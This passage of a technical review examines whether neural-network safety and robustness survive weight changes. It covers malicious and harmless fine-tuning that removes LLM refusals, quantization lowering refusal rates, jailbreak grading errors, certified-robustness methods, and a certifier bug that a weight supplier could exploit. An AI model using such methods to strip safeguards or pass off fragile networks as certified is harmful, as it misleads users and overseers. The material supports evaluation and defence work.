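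Hossain and colleagues themselves applied seven defences to three base models. Under malicious attacks, four of the defences scored within 0.04 of the undefended model on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

The defences did better against a weaker attack that used less training and only a small share of harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of one defence, Booster, it cut Qwen3-8B's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Defences like these might therefore help against careless or poorly resourced tampering, though none withstood the full attack.

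Larger models did not seem safer. In preliminary tests with one type of fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

A single score after the attack doesn't show how long a safeguard lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore measured 11 models every 100 steps during fine-tuning. At each step $t$ they multiplied safety, the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, by capability, its average accuracy on three general tests. They then combined the products over the whole run:

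$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t)\cdot \mathrm{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

The reported scores are apparently averages over the run. A model with 60% safety and 50% capability throughout would score 0.30.

LAT scored 0.321 and RR 0.297, while an undefended Llama scored 0.316. The undefended model was a slightly newer version, and each test had only 100 questions, so these differences mean little. TAR came last, at 0.145 in the table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. That is well below chance, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers.

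A good score can mean that a model's safeguards are durable or only that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini ranked first, at 0.358, without any of the three tamper defences. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its high-quality synthetic training data may explain this.

Such tests are still rare before release. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model with known reported results from adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

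### Quantization

People who run chat models on laptops and phones usually use 4-bit copies. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers stayed within two points of the original or improved, but refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. This resembles the adversarial parameters of Yu and colleagues, except that the harm was unintended.

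The damage depended heavily on the quantization method. Seven of the nine cases were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample data to decide how to round. Refusal never changed by more than three points in the formats with roughly 5 to 8 bits per weight from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found smaller effects that went in both directions. The study compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies:

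- Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply that had been started for it in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.
- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

None of the main 8-bit copies showed a significant change.

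The two studies got different results even for the same model. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each lowered refusals by more than 20 points in Llama-3.2-3B. In Kaya's jailbreak test, AWQ barely changed that model's compliance and GPTQ lowered it by 5.2 points. The studies used different prompts and probably different quantization software. Both found little effect from llama.cpp's usual 4-bit format.

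Kaya also tested whether any weight change of the same size as the rounding error would have the same effect. If $E$ is the rounding error, the 4-bit copy has weights $W + E$. Kaya built other copies by shuffling $E$, replacing it with random noise of the same size, or scaling it by a factor $a$ to give $W + aE$. The effect grew almost in proportion to $a$, and reversing the error ($a = -1$) appeared to reverse the effect. Across the six shuffled or random copies, the effect averaged close to zero for both models that had shifted.

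The six copies of Llama-3.2-3B varied widely around their average, with changes in compliance ranging from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The real rounding error changed compliance by about −10 points, which is outside this range, but six copies are too few to show that rounding is unusually harmful. The result fits a simpler explanation, that each small weight change raises or lowers refusal and only the average over many changes is near zero. A user runs one particular copy, so a near-zero average doesn't show that refusal is unchanged in that copy.

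Measuring a model's general quality may not reveal a change in how it responds to jailbreak prompts. At half the real rounding error, the likelihood that Llama-3.2-3B assigned to harmless text barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) suggests that two other ordinary changes, hardware faults and random noise in the weights, may also be enough to weaken safety training.

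### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In tests by Hossain and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning weakened refusal, but less than malicious fine-tuning did. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. CRL lowered the score after harmless fine-tuning to 0.26 but did not change the score after malicious attacks.

The 0.35 figure probably overstates the typical risk, because Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful of the 40 configurations, whereas someone adapting a model for a business would choose settings that suit the task. But that user would have no reason to check for lost robustness, since fine-tuning on harmless data reduced the models' general ability only slightly.

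For the unlearned models, harmless fine-tuning can defeat the purpose of the training, as it did with RepNoise and TAR. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers could make more modest claims, such as that a safeguard survives ordinary fine-tuning, and test them separately from claims about determined attackers.

### Where the comparison with image classifiers fails

Attacks on image classifiers are usually limited to small changes to the image, but prompts have no equivalent limit. A jailbreak can be much longer than the original request and look nothing like it. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, so no search can cover more than a tiny fraction. Robust accuracy therefore depends even more on which attacks the evaluator tries for language models than for image classifiers.

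Grading adds another source of error. An image classifier's answer can be checked against a known label, but someone has to judge whether a language model's reply is harmful. Kaya's automatic judge found harmful content in 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, while Kaya's own hand labelling found it in 38.3%. The two sets of labels differed mostly on replies cut off by the length limit. The estimated effect of 4-bit quantization was 6.2 points using the judge's labels and 19.4 using the human ones, with a wide margin of error.

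Kadadekar's two judges agreed on 89.9% of the items, but both were language models and could make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem.

Single replies are also unstable. The judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of prompts in Kaya's 8-bit copies, although the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. Comparing a few example replies before and after a weight change can therefore suggest an effect where there is none.

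The fine-tuning tests on language models also limit weight changes differently. They limit how much general ability the model loses, while the attack by Yu and colleagues limits how far the weights move. A model could be insensitive to every small weight change and still fail the fine-tuning tests, because enough training can teach it almost any behaviour. The useful measure is how much work an attacker needs to do. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

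Most of these tests also change either the prompt or the weights, not both. After fine-tuning a model, researchers usually give it plain harmful requests, which tests whether it still refuses them but not whether it still resists jailbreaks. Kaya tested the quantized copies with jailbreaks, but took them from a fixed collection. As with reused adversarial images, this could make the 4-bit copy look more robust than it is, because a new search might find prompts that work on it but not on the original.

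## Does a robustness certificate still hold after the weights change?

A robustness certificate is a theorem about one function, so a network with altered weights needs its own proof. The altered network may be as robust as the original, or it may have lost nearly all its robustness, like the ResNet-56 that Yu and colleagues attacked. Sometimes a developer can get the new proof with little computation by measuring how often the two networks disagree. A few certificates allow for weight changes, but most of those do not cover changes to the input.

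### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz bound

One kind of certificate compares the winning class's lead with how fast an attacker can reduce it. The lead over another class is the margin, $f_j(x) - f_i(x)$, where $f_j$ is the highest logit. A Lipschitz bound $L_{ij}$ limits how fast the margin can change: if the image moves by a Euclidean distance $d$, the margin changes by at most $L_{ij}\,d$. The answer therefore stays the same for every change shorter than

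$$r(x) = \min_{i \neq j} \frac{f_j(x) - f_i(x)}{L_{ij}}$$

With a margin of 3 and a bound of 2, the attacker has to move the image by at least 1.5.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, derive the bound layer by layer for a ReLU network without biases. A layer's matrix $W^m$ can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, $\|W^m\|_2$. Two inputs a distance $d$ apart are therefore at most $\|W^m\|_2\,d$ apart after the multiplication, and ReLU never moves them further apart. In the last layer, only the difference between two rows of the matrix affects the gap between two logits. Multiplying the factors together gives

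$$L_{ij} = \|W^n_j - W^n_i\|_2 \prod_{m=1}^{n-1} \|W^m\|_2$$

Small increases in these factors compound. If each of ten layers' norms grows by 2%, the product grows by about 22%, because $1.02^{10} \approx 1.22$. That cuts the certified radius by about 18%, even if the margin is unchanged. The certificate then guarantees less, though the network isn't necessarily easier to fool.

A 2% change to each weight can raise a norm by much more than 2%, because the weights in a matrix may partly cancel. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix of 1s and −1s has a norm of 10 if its rows are perpendicular and each add up to 10. Adding 0.1 to every entry changes each weight by only 10% of its size but doubles the norm to 20.

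### Randomized smoothing

In large networks the product of norms is usually far above the network's real sensitivity. Randomized smoothing avoids the product by treating the network as a black box. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and outputs the class that the network chooses most often. If the network gives that class to a noisy copy with probability $p$, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within the Euclidean radius

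$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $p = 0.99$ it gives 2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues proved this result in 2019. Moving the image moves its whole cloud of noisy copies. The attacker gains most if all the misclassified copies lie behind a flat boundary directly in the path of the move. If 1% of the copies are behind it, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, which is a distance of 1.16 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Moving the centre that far puts it on the boundary, so half the copies are misclassified. Any other arrangement of the errors requires at least as long a move to misclassify half the copies.

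Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the certifier classifies a large sample of noisy copies and calculates a lower bound on $p$ that holds with a chosen level of confidence. If the bound isn't above one half, it issues no certificate. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network, and its radius is measured in Euclidean distance. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74, so a radius of 1.16 doesn't cover every change allowed under the usual 8/255 limit.

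### Transferring a smoothing certificate to new weights

Suppose new weights change the network's answer on at most 5% of the noisy copies of an image. In the worst case, the network previously assigned all of those copies to the winning class. Then $p$ is at least 0.94 instead of 0.99, and the radius is at least 0.78 instead of 1.16.

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, turn this argument into a method. They call the limit on disagreement $\zeta$ and certify the altered network within $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta)$, provided that $p - \zeta$ is above one half. They measured $\zeta$ on 500 images per dataset, using 1,000 noisy copies of each:

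| Change | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Removing the smallest 10% of weights | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The true rates of disagreement are probably lower, because with only 1,000 copies, even a network that never disagreed with the original would get an upper limit of about 0.5% at 99.5% confidence.

The method saves time because the probability of a rare event takes fewer samples to estimate than that of a common one. To estimate a probability to within half a percentage point at 99% confidence, Ugare and colleagues need 41,500 samples if the true value is 5%, but 216,900 if it is 50%. They also store the random seeds from the first certification, so they can compare both networks on the same noisy copies without running the original again. They report that certification was up to 4.1 times as fast as starting again. *Fast Certification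 of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023), which adapts the method to networks that relate images to text, gives the example of using 10,000 samples instead of 100,000.

The transfer works less well when $p$ is very close to 1, because small changes in $p$ then change the radius a lot. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.999$, the radius is 1.55, and subtracting a $\zeta$ of 0.01 from $p$ reduces it to 1.15. In such cases, Ugare and colleagues certify the altered network directly from new samples.

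The argument doesn't depend on why the weights changed, so it also applies to deliberate tampering. In the classifier with 101 inputs, raising 100 spare weights from 0 to 0.1 didn't change the output on the unaltered input. But noise also alters the spare inputs, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the weight change lowers $p$ from 0.977 to 0.921 and the certified radius from 1 to 0.71. This drop correctly measures the Euclidean damage, but it greatly understates the damage from an attacker who may move every input by the same amount. The radius for that attack fell from 1 to 1/11.

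### Reusing an exact proof

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that no permitted input change alters the classification or finds one that does. Most use branch and bound. The verifier first calculates a rough lower bound on the margin over all permitted inputs. If that bound is negative, it picks one ReLU unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit is active and one where it isn't. Each case is simpler and gives a tighter bound. The verifier keeps splitting until it proves every case or finds a real counterexample.

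*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, IVAN, that reuses the tree of cases from the original proof when the weights change. IVAN keeps the splits that helped, drops those that didn't, and calculates new limits for the altered network in each remaining case. In the paper's small worked example, this reduces the number of calculations from nine to three. Because IVAN recalculates the limits, a poor choice of splits can slow the verification but can't produce a false certificate.

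The speedup was largest for proofs that took a long time from scratch. In the best case, IVAN cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a factor of 43. The average speedup was a factor of 2.4 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and 3.8 for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The table gives the speedup after rounding the weights and after random changes to every weight. Values below 1 mean that reuse was slower than starting from scratch.

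| Network | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

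At a budget of 10%, which Yu and colleagues used in their strongest attack, the old plan was no longer worth keeping for four of the five networks. All five networks are small, with 512 to 9,508 units. A related technique, which reuses proof templates, also brings modest gains. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that it is at most 2.10 times as fast as no reuse on MNIST and 1.86 times as fast on CIFAR-10.

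A proof can also transfer directly if the two networks' logits are close enough. If no logit differs by more than $\tau$ on any permitted input, no margin differs by more than $2\tau$. For example, if one network has a proven margin of 1, any network whose logits stay within 0.4 of its own on those inputs is also certified, with a margin of at least 0.2. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses such a rule in the opposite direction. It proves robustness for a pruned network, which is easier to analyse, and transfers the result to the original. Finding $\tau$ is difficult because it has to hold for every permitted input, including those an attacker would choose, so comparing the two networks on test images is not enough.

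### When the arithmetic differs from the proof

Proofs about networks usually assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100 million + 1) − 100 million equals 0, because 100 million + 1 rounds to 100 million, but (100 million − 100 million) + 1 equals 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different logits from the same weights. A certifier can also round a Lipschitz bound down and so certify an image whose margin is too small.

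Tobler and colleagues found much larger errors in a certifier that Leino and colleagues had released with a method for training robust networks. They took an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. This rescaling hardly affects what a ReLU network computes, but a bug made the certifier's Lipschitz bound far too small when some weights were small. The certifier certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust to changes of length up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

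Someone who supplies a network's initial weights could exploit this bug even if the victim trains the network robustly afterwards. A supplier could also publish a fragile network that the buyer's own certifier would wrongly certify as robust. This is worse than an out-of-date certificate because rerunning the certifier gives the same wrong answer.

The certifier had two more flaws. It approved any input whose logits were all equal, at any radius, so an attacker could search for an input that made every logit zero. And for networks with very small weights, floating-point rounding turned the Lipschitz bound into exactly 0, which made the certified radius unlimited.

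The method for calculating norms was also unsafe in principle. The power method repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by $W^\top W$ until it points in the direction that $W$ stretches most. Until then, the norm estimate is too low, which makes the certified radius too large.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose software checks mathematical proofs about the code. Instead of the power method, they use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix $M$ with $M^\top M$ a total of $n$ times, measures the square root of the sum of squared entries, and undoes the repeated squaring:

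$$\|M\|_2 \le \|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n}, \qquad M_{k+1} = M_k^\top M_k, \quad M_0 = M$$

Suppose a matrix has singular values of 5 and 3. The first estimate is $\sqrt{5^2 + 3^2} = 5.83$. One step squares the singular values to 25 and 9, and the estimate drops to 5.15. After two steps it is 5.01. Each step makes the largest value larger relative to the other, so the estimate approaches 5. It never falls below 5, so stopping early is safe.

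The program calculates with exact fractions. To keep the numbers manageable, it cuts them off after 16 decimal places and adds an upper bound on the resulting error to the norm. It also rounds every square root up.

These precautions barely reduce certified robustness. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the new certifier certified 95.74% of test images for changes of length up to 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the old one. Attacks showed that the true share of robust images couldn't be more than 1.72 points higher. On CIFAR-10, which was harder, the network classified only 57.7% of images correctly, and 35.95% were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.141. More advanced networks reach 78.1% at that radius, but their certifiers have no machine-checked proof.

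The program can certify an output in about 8 milliseconds because it calculates the network's Lipschitz bounds once and stores them. That calculation took 20 minutes for a network trained on FashionMNIST and hours for the CIFAR-10 network. The owner has to repeat it after any weight change, because the proof guarantees a correct answer only if the stored bounds were calculated for the network in use. The certification step itself does not read the weights.

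The certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain. They define robustness for a network that computes exactly, but a deployed network usually rounds as it calculates its logits.

### Smoothing with integers

Quantized networks often run on chips that handle only whole numbers, so they can't add ordinary Gaussian noise. Rounding the noise in advance would suit the hardware, but the proof behind the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ assumes unrounded noise. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) instead draw the noise directly from values on the quantization grid, giving each value $k$ a probability proportional to $e^{-k^2/2\sigma^2}$.

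They then derive a radius like the usual one, with the discrete distribution in place of $\Phi$. It covers attacks that also stay on the grid, which is reasonable for images stored as whole numbers. On CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, they report accuracy similar to that of floating-point smoothing, with inference four to five times as fast.

The printed proof may need a correction because it appears to treat the noise as having the same distribution in every direction. That is true of ordinary Gaussian noise but only approximately so on a grid, where moving along one pixel axis is different from moving diagonally. The error is probably small if the noise is wide compared with the grid spacing.

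This approach certifies the quantized network itself, so no guarantee has to carry over from the original network. Like any other certificate, this one no longer holds if the stored weights change.

### Certificates that allow for weight changes

Some certificates cover changes to the weights for a fixed input. In *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization* (2019), Murthy, Das and Islam ask whether any setting of the weights within $\delta$ of the trained values changes the label of a given input. They translate the question into a formula and pass it to a solver. If the formula has no solution, no weights within $\delta$ of the trained values change the label.

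They also define a global version, in which every input in a region must keep its label. This is usually impossible, because inputs very close to a decision boundary change class after almost any weight change. They therefore exempt inputs near the boundary and calculate how wide the exempt band has to be. One example network has three hidden units and guesses an athlete's sex from height and weight. Changes of up to 0.005 per weight required a band of up to 0.082 on the network's 0–1 output scale with ReLU units, and up to 0.268 with linear units.

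Two of their results can't both be right. They report that the largest possible shift in the ReLU network's output is 0.166 when each weight may move by up to 0.005, but only 0.083 when each may move by up to 0.01. The wider range includes the narrower one, so its maximum can't be smaller.

Weng and colleagues (2020) also certify weights. As Evans and Tanner describe it, their method computes regions around the trained weights within which the network's prediction provably does not change.

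A guarantee of this kind for one fixed input doesn't rule out adversarial parameters. For the unaltered input in the example with 101 inputs, it would permit changes of any size to the spare weights, including changes that leave almost no robustness.

The global version can fill this gap. If one certificate shows that the original network gives the same answer for every image within some radius, and a second shows that no permitted weight change alters any label in that region, then every permitted network is robust there. This holds only if the exempt band does not overlap the region. Murthy and colleagues tested only networks with two inputs.

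### Covering inputs and weights together

The Lipschitz certificate can also be extended to cover both kinds of change. Suppose a weight change may alter each of ten layers by a matrix whose norm is at most 2% of that layer's norm. The Lipschitz bound can then grow by 22%, as before, but the margin can shrink as well. In a network without biases, the weight change alone can shift the margin by up to

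$$\big(1.02^{10} - 1\big)\,L\,\|x\|_2 \approx 0.22\,L\,\|x\|_2$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with a length of 28 and a bound $L$ of 2, the margin could shift by 12, so a margin of 3 is not enough to guarantee robustness. A guarantee can survive only if the compounded growth is smaller than the original radius divided by the length of the image. For a radius of 0.141, that limit is about 0.5% for the whole network, or 0.05% per layer.

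The bound that Tsai and colleagues derived for attacks on images and weights together can also serve as a joint certificate. If it is negative for every wrong class, no permitted combination of image and weight changes alters the network's prediction. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) gives versions for weight changes alone, whether in one layer, all layers or a chosen set. These bounds are probably loose, so they may fail to certify networks that would remain robust.

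Restricting the change to the last layer gives a much more useful joint guarantee. Ugare and colleagues prove one as part of their work on IVAN. Suppose the verifier has shown that the margin is at least $b$ for every permitted input, and that the signal entering the last layer is never longer than $H$. The same proof still works if the last layer changes by no more than

$$\|\Delta W\|_F \le \frac{b}{\sqrt{2}\,H}$$

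If $b = 1$ and $H = 10$, the certificate still holds for every permitted input after any last-layer change totaling up to 0.07, and there is no need to run the verifier again. This doesn't help with quantization or pruning, which usually change every layer.

### Bit flips and listed edits

Bit flips can produce only a finite number of altered networks, so in principle a verifier could check each one, with a proof that also covers input changes. The bit-flip attack described earlier flipped 13 of the 93 million bits in a quantized ResNet-18. Covering every one-bit change to that network would take 93 million proofs, and covering pairs alone would take about four quadrillion.

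A verifier could instead treat a stored weight as an interval that contains every value a bit flip can produce. But an interval wide enough to cover a flip of the highest bit also includes many values that no single flip can reach, so the resulting bound would often be too loose to prove anything. Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that the protections in use are redundancy and error-correcting codes for the memory, not verification.

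In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) certify a list of weight edits instead of a range of weight values. Each edit sets a weight to zero or flips its sign. The edited weights are in the output layer, which turns the model's activations into a score for each possible next token. They guarantee that every combination of the listed edits preserves all predictions on a declared set of inputs.

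For a given prediction, one calculation can cover every combination of the permitted edits, so there is no need to test each one. If the leading token is ahead by 2 and all the edits together could reduce its lead by at most 1.5, the prediction stays the same whichever edits are applied. With 100 permitted edits, there are about $10^{30}$ such combinations.

For text outside the declared set, the guarantee is statistical. Eamaz and Soltanalian test fresh samples to put an upper bound on the probability that any permitted combination changes a prediction on new text, and they report these bounds for OLMoE-1B-7B and SmolLM2-1.7B. For example, if 300 fresh samples show no change, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar texts would show one.

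This certificate doesn't establish robustness against attacks on the input. Attackers search for jailbreaks rather than sampling them at random from ordinary text, so a model that meets a 1% limit on typical text can still fail on every prompt an attacker would choose. Under the certificate, the edited model also keeps the original's behavior on the declared set, including any compliance with harmful requests.

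### How hard is verification with uncertain weights?

Two preprints from 2026 give reasons to doubt that a complete verifier can handle uncertain weights efficiently in every case. Even with fixed weights, verifying a ReLU network is hard in the worst case. A counterexample is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly for every network. Wurm proves that letting the weights vary leads to a class of problems that is probably harder, the existential theory of the reals.

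Problems in this class amount to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. For example, the equations $ab = 1$ and $a + b = 3$ have a real solution, but $a$ and $b$ are both irrational, so nobody can write them out in full as decimals or fractions for someone else to check. With many equations, the solutions can be far more complicated. A problem is complete for the class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently.

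When the weights are uncertain, the equations contain products of two unknowns, because each unit multiplies its weights by its input signals. With fixed weights, only the signals are unknown, so the equations stay linear apart from the ReLU cases.

Wurm's proof uses networks that encode equations. The only input is fixed at 1, so multiplying it by a weight $a$ produces the signal $a$. A second stored weight, $q$, is used in two places, multiplying the input to produce $q$ and the signal $a$ to produce $qa$. The output condition requires $q$ to equal a third weight $b$, and $qa$ to equal 1, so $ab = 1$. Conditions on sums of outputs give equations such as $a + b = c$, and these two kinds of equation are enough to encode every problem in the class.

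Uncertain weights make verification difficult even for a network without ReLU units. With fixed weights, linear programming verifies such a network in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. With uncertain weights, the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, even when each weight can vary only within a tiny range. This holds even if the ranges shrink as any fixed power of the number of weights, so tighter hardware tolerances don't remove the difficulty. The proof fixes the input, so the difficulty applies even to certificates that cover only weight changes.

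The result depends on several assumptions:

- At least some stored weights appear in two places in the network. This is normal in convolutional networks, but Wurm leaves open what happens if every weight appears only once.
- Many weights are uncertain at the same time. The case of a single corrupted weight is also open.
- Each weight can take any real value in its box. A flipped bit offers only a finite choice. One could guess the flipped bits and the input together and then check the guess efficiently, so that problem is no harder, in this sense, than finding an adversarial example for fixed weights.

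Developers therefore can't simply add the weights as variables to a verifier built for linear constraints. Wurm suggests methods that bound polynomials or divide each weight's range into smaller intervals, but notes that these methods lack the completeness of current tools.

Random noise in the weights doesn't make exact verification easy either. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers an opponent who designs a network that is hard to verify, after which random noise slightly changes every weight and bias. The noise could remove the difficulty if it depended on a precise arrangement of weights, and such noise does explain why some other algorithms with bad worst cases are fast in practice.

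Soltanalian encodes logic puzzles as networks with one hidden layer. Each puzzle has $m$ conditions, and it is hard to distinguish puzzles where all the conditions can hold at once from puzzles where at most 90% can. The network's largest output is at least $m/60$ above a threshold for one kind of puzzle and at least $m/60$ below it for the other. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to $m$, but when the noise has a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005), its effect is almost always smaller than this margin, and the chance that it changes the correct answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$. A fast verifier for the noisy networks would therefore distinguish the two kinds of puzzle.

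The conclusion assumes that randomized algorithms can't efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The verifier here examines a single known network after the noise has changed its weights once, whereas Wurm's verifier has to account for every set of weights in the boxes.

Both authors disclose that language models helped them develop their arguments, and the proofs are recent enough that other researchers may still find errors. Even if the proofs are correct, they concern the hardest networks an opponent could construct. Soltanalian notes that verification may still be fast for trained networks with large margins, few inputs or few ReLU units that can switch on and off. Both results apply only to verifiers that must always reach an answer. Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing avoid the problem because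 they are allowed to leave a robust network uncertified.

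## What should a robustness evaluation test and report?

A robustness score is useful only to people who run the network it was measured on. An evaluation should therefore identify the weights it tested and, if they are likely to change, measure how the change affects the score. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, doesn't do this and doesn't need to for its purpose.

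### What RobustBench tests

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, one leaderboard limits image changes to the usual 8/255 and another limits them to a Euclidean distance of 0.5. Other leaderboards measure accuracy on images with fog, blur and similar damage that no attacker chose.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets three conditions for the networks it accepts. A network's gradient with respect to the image must generally be nonzero, its answers must not depend on chance, and it must not run an optimization while classifying. Networks that break these rules often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. Developers must also publish a paper and share the weights with the organizers, though not necessarily with the public.

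The organizers run AutoAttack themselves and lower an entry's score if anyone submits a stronger attack. They flag an entry if Square Attack lowers its score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. One flagged network had a self-reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced it to 7.40%.

The top CIFAR-10 network in the current documentation from Croce and colleagues has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The record for each network gives its architecture, the input limit, both accuracies and whether it used extra training data, but has no field for a hash of the weights, the number format or results on altered copies. Pruned networks, including one from *HYDRA* with 57.14% robust accuracy, appear as separate entries, and the leaderboard doesn't show how much robustness a listed network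 loses when pruned. Despite their names, the available "bit_error" and "color_quant" corruptions damage images, not weights.

Read strictly, the rule about gradients would even exclude networks that round their intermediate values, as quantized networks often do.

The published scores can still be correct. RobustBench compares fixed networks under one kind of input attack, which is a sensible way to learn which training methods work. If a network scores 60% and its compressed copy scores 20%, the 60% is still right for the original, but it would be a mistake to quote it for the copy. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result "does not guarantee the safety" of a deployed model, because real attackers may not limit themselves to the image changes the benchmark covers.

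They also describe several other suites as of 2021. RobustML collects developers' claims alongside outside attempts to refute them, DEEPSEC combines many attacks with many defences, and RayS ranks networks against an attack that uses only the predicted class. They don't mention altered weights in any of these descriptions. TamperBench does test altered copies, but only of language models.

### Which network did the evaluator test?

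A report should include a hash of the weights, the number format, the software versions and how the software prepares images, so that someone else can repeat the test on the same network. Croce and colleagues found that using different versions of two common software packages changed the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet network by up to 0.16 percentage points (eight of 5,000 images). They suspect the cause is small differences in how the packages resize images.

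RobustBench's software includes an optional check that each network's clean accuracy on 10,000 images matches the recorded figure. This should catch a corrupted download or a wrong file, but it can miss adversarial parameters, which are designed to preserve clean accuracy. A hash check would also catch adversarial parameters, provided the reference hash is trustworthy.

The evaluator should test the version that people will run. If a phone will run the network in 8 bits, an attack should count only if it succeeds on the 8-bit network with the phone's arithmetic. Phones may not give access to gradients, but the evaluator can search for adversarial examples on a simulated copy and then try them on the device. Customers who fine-tune a network have to test it again themselves, because ordinary fine-tuning can remove almost all robustness and the developer can't test the result in advance.

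### Measuring a curve instead of a point

For changes that nobody can test in advance, the evaluator can perturb the weights and see how fast the score falls. Write $A(w)$ for the robust accuracy of a network with weights $w$, under an input attack that the evaluator reruns for those weights. For each budget $b$, two numbers are useful:

$$A_{\text{random}}(b) = \mathbb{E}_{\|\nu\| = b}\big[A(w+\nu)\big], \qquad A_{\text{worst}}(b) = \min_{\|\nu\|\le b} A(w+\nu)$$

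Average robustness over random weight changes helps estimate the effect of faults and rounding, while the minimum helps estimate the effect of tampering. Yu and colleagues' results for ResNet-56 show that neither measure can replace the other.

The 0.2-point rule from RobustBench can also be a warning of gradient masking in an altered copy, and it takes little compute. A sudden gain from Square Attack suggests that the gradient attacks have stopped working.

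The worst-case search should produce one altered network for the whole test set, choosing the weights on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another. The report should give clean accuracy at every budget and state how large a drop in clean accuracy the search allowed.

The true worst-case curve can't rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. If a search finds 20% at a budget of 2% and 25% at a budget of 5%, the search at 5% missed the more damaging change found at 2%, and the evaluator should report 20% for both.

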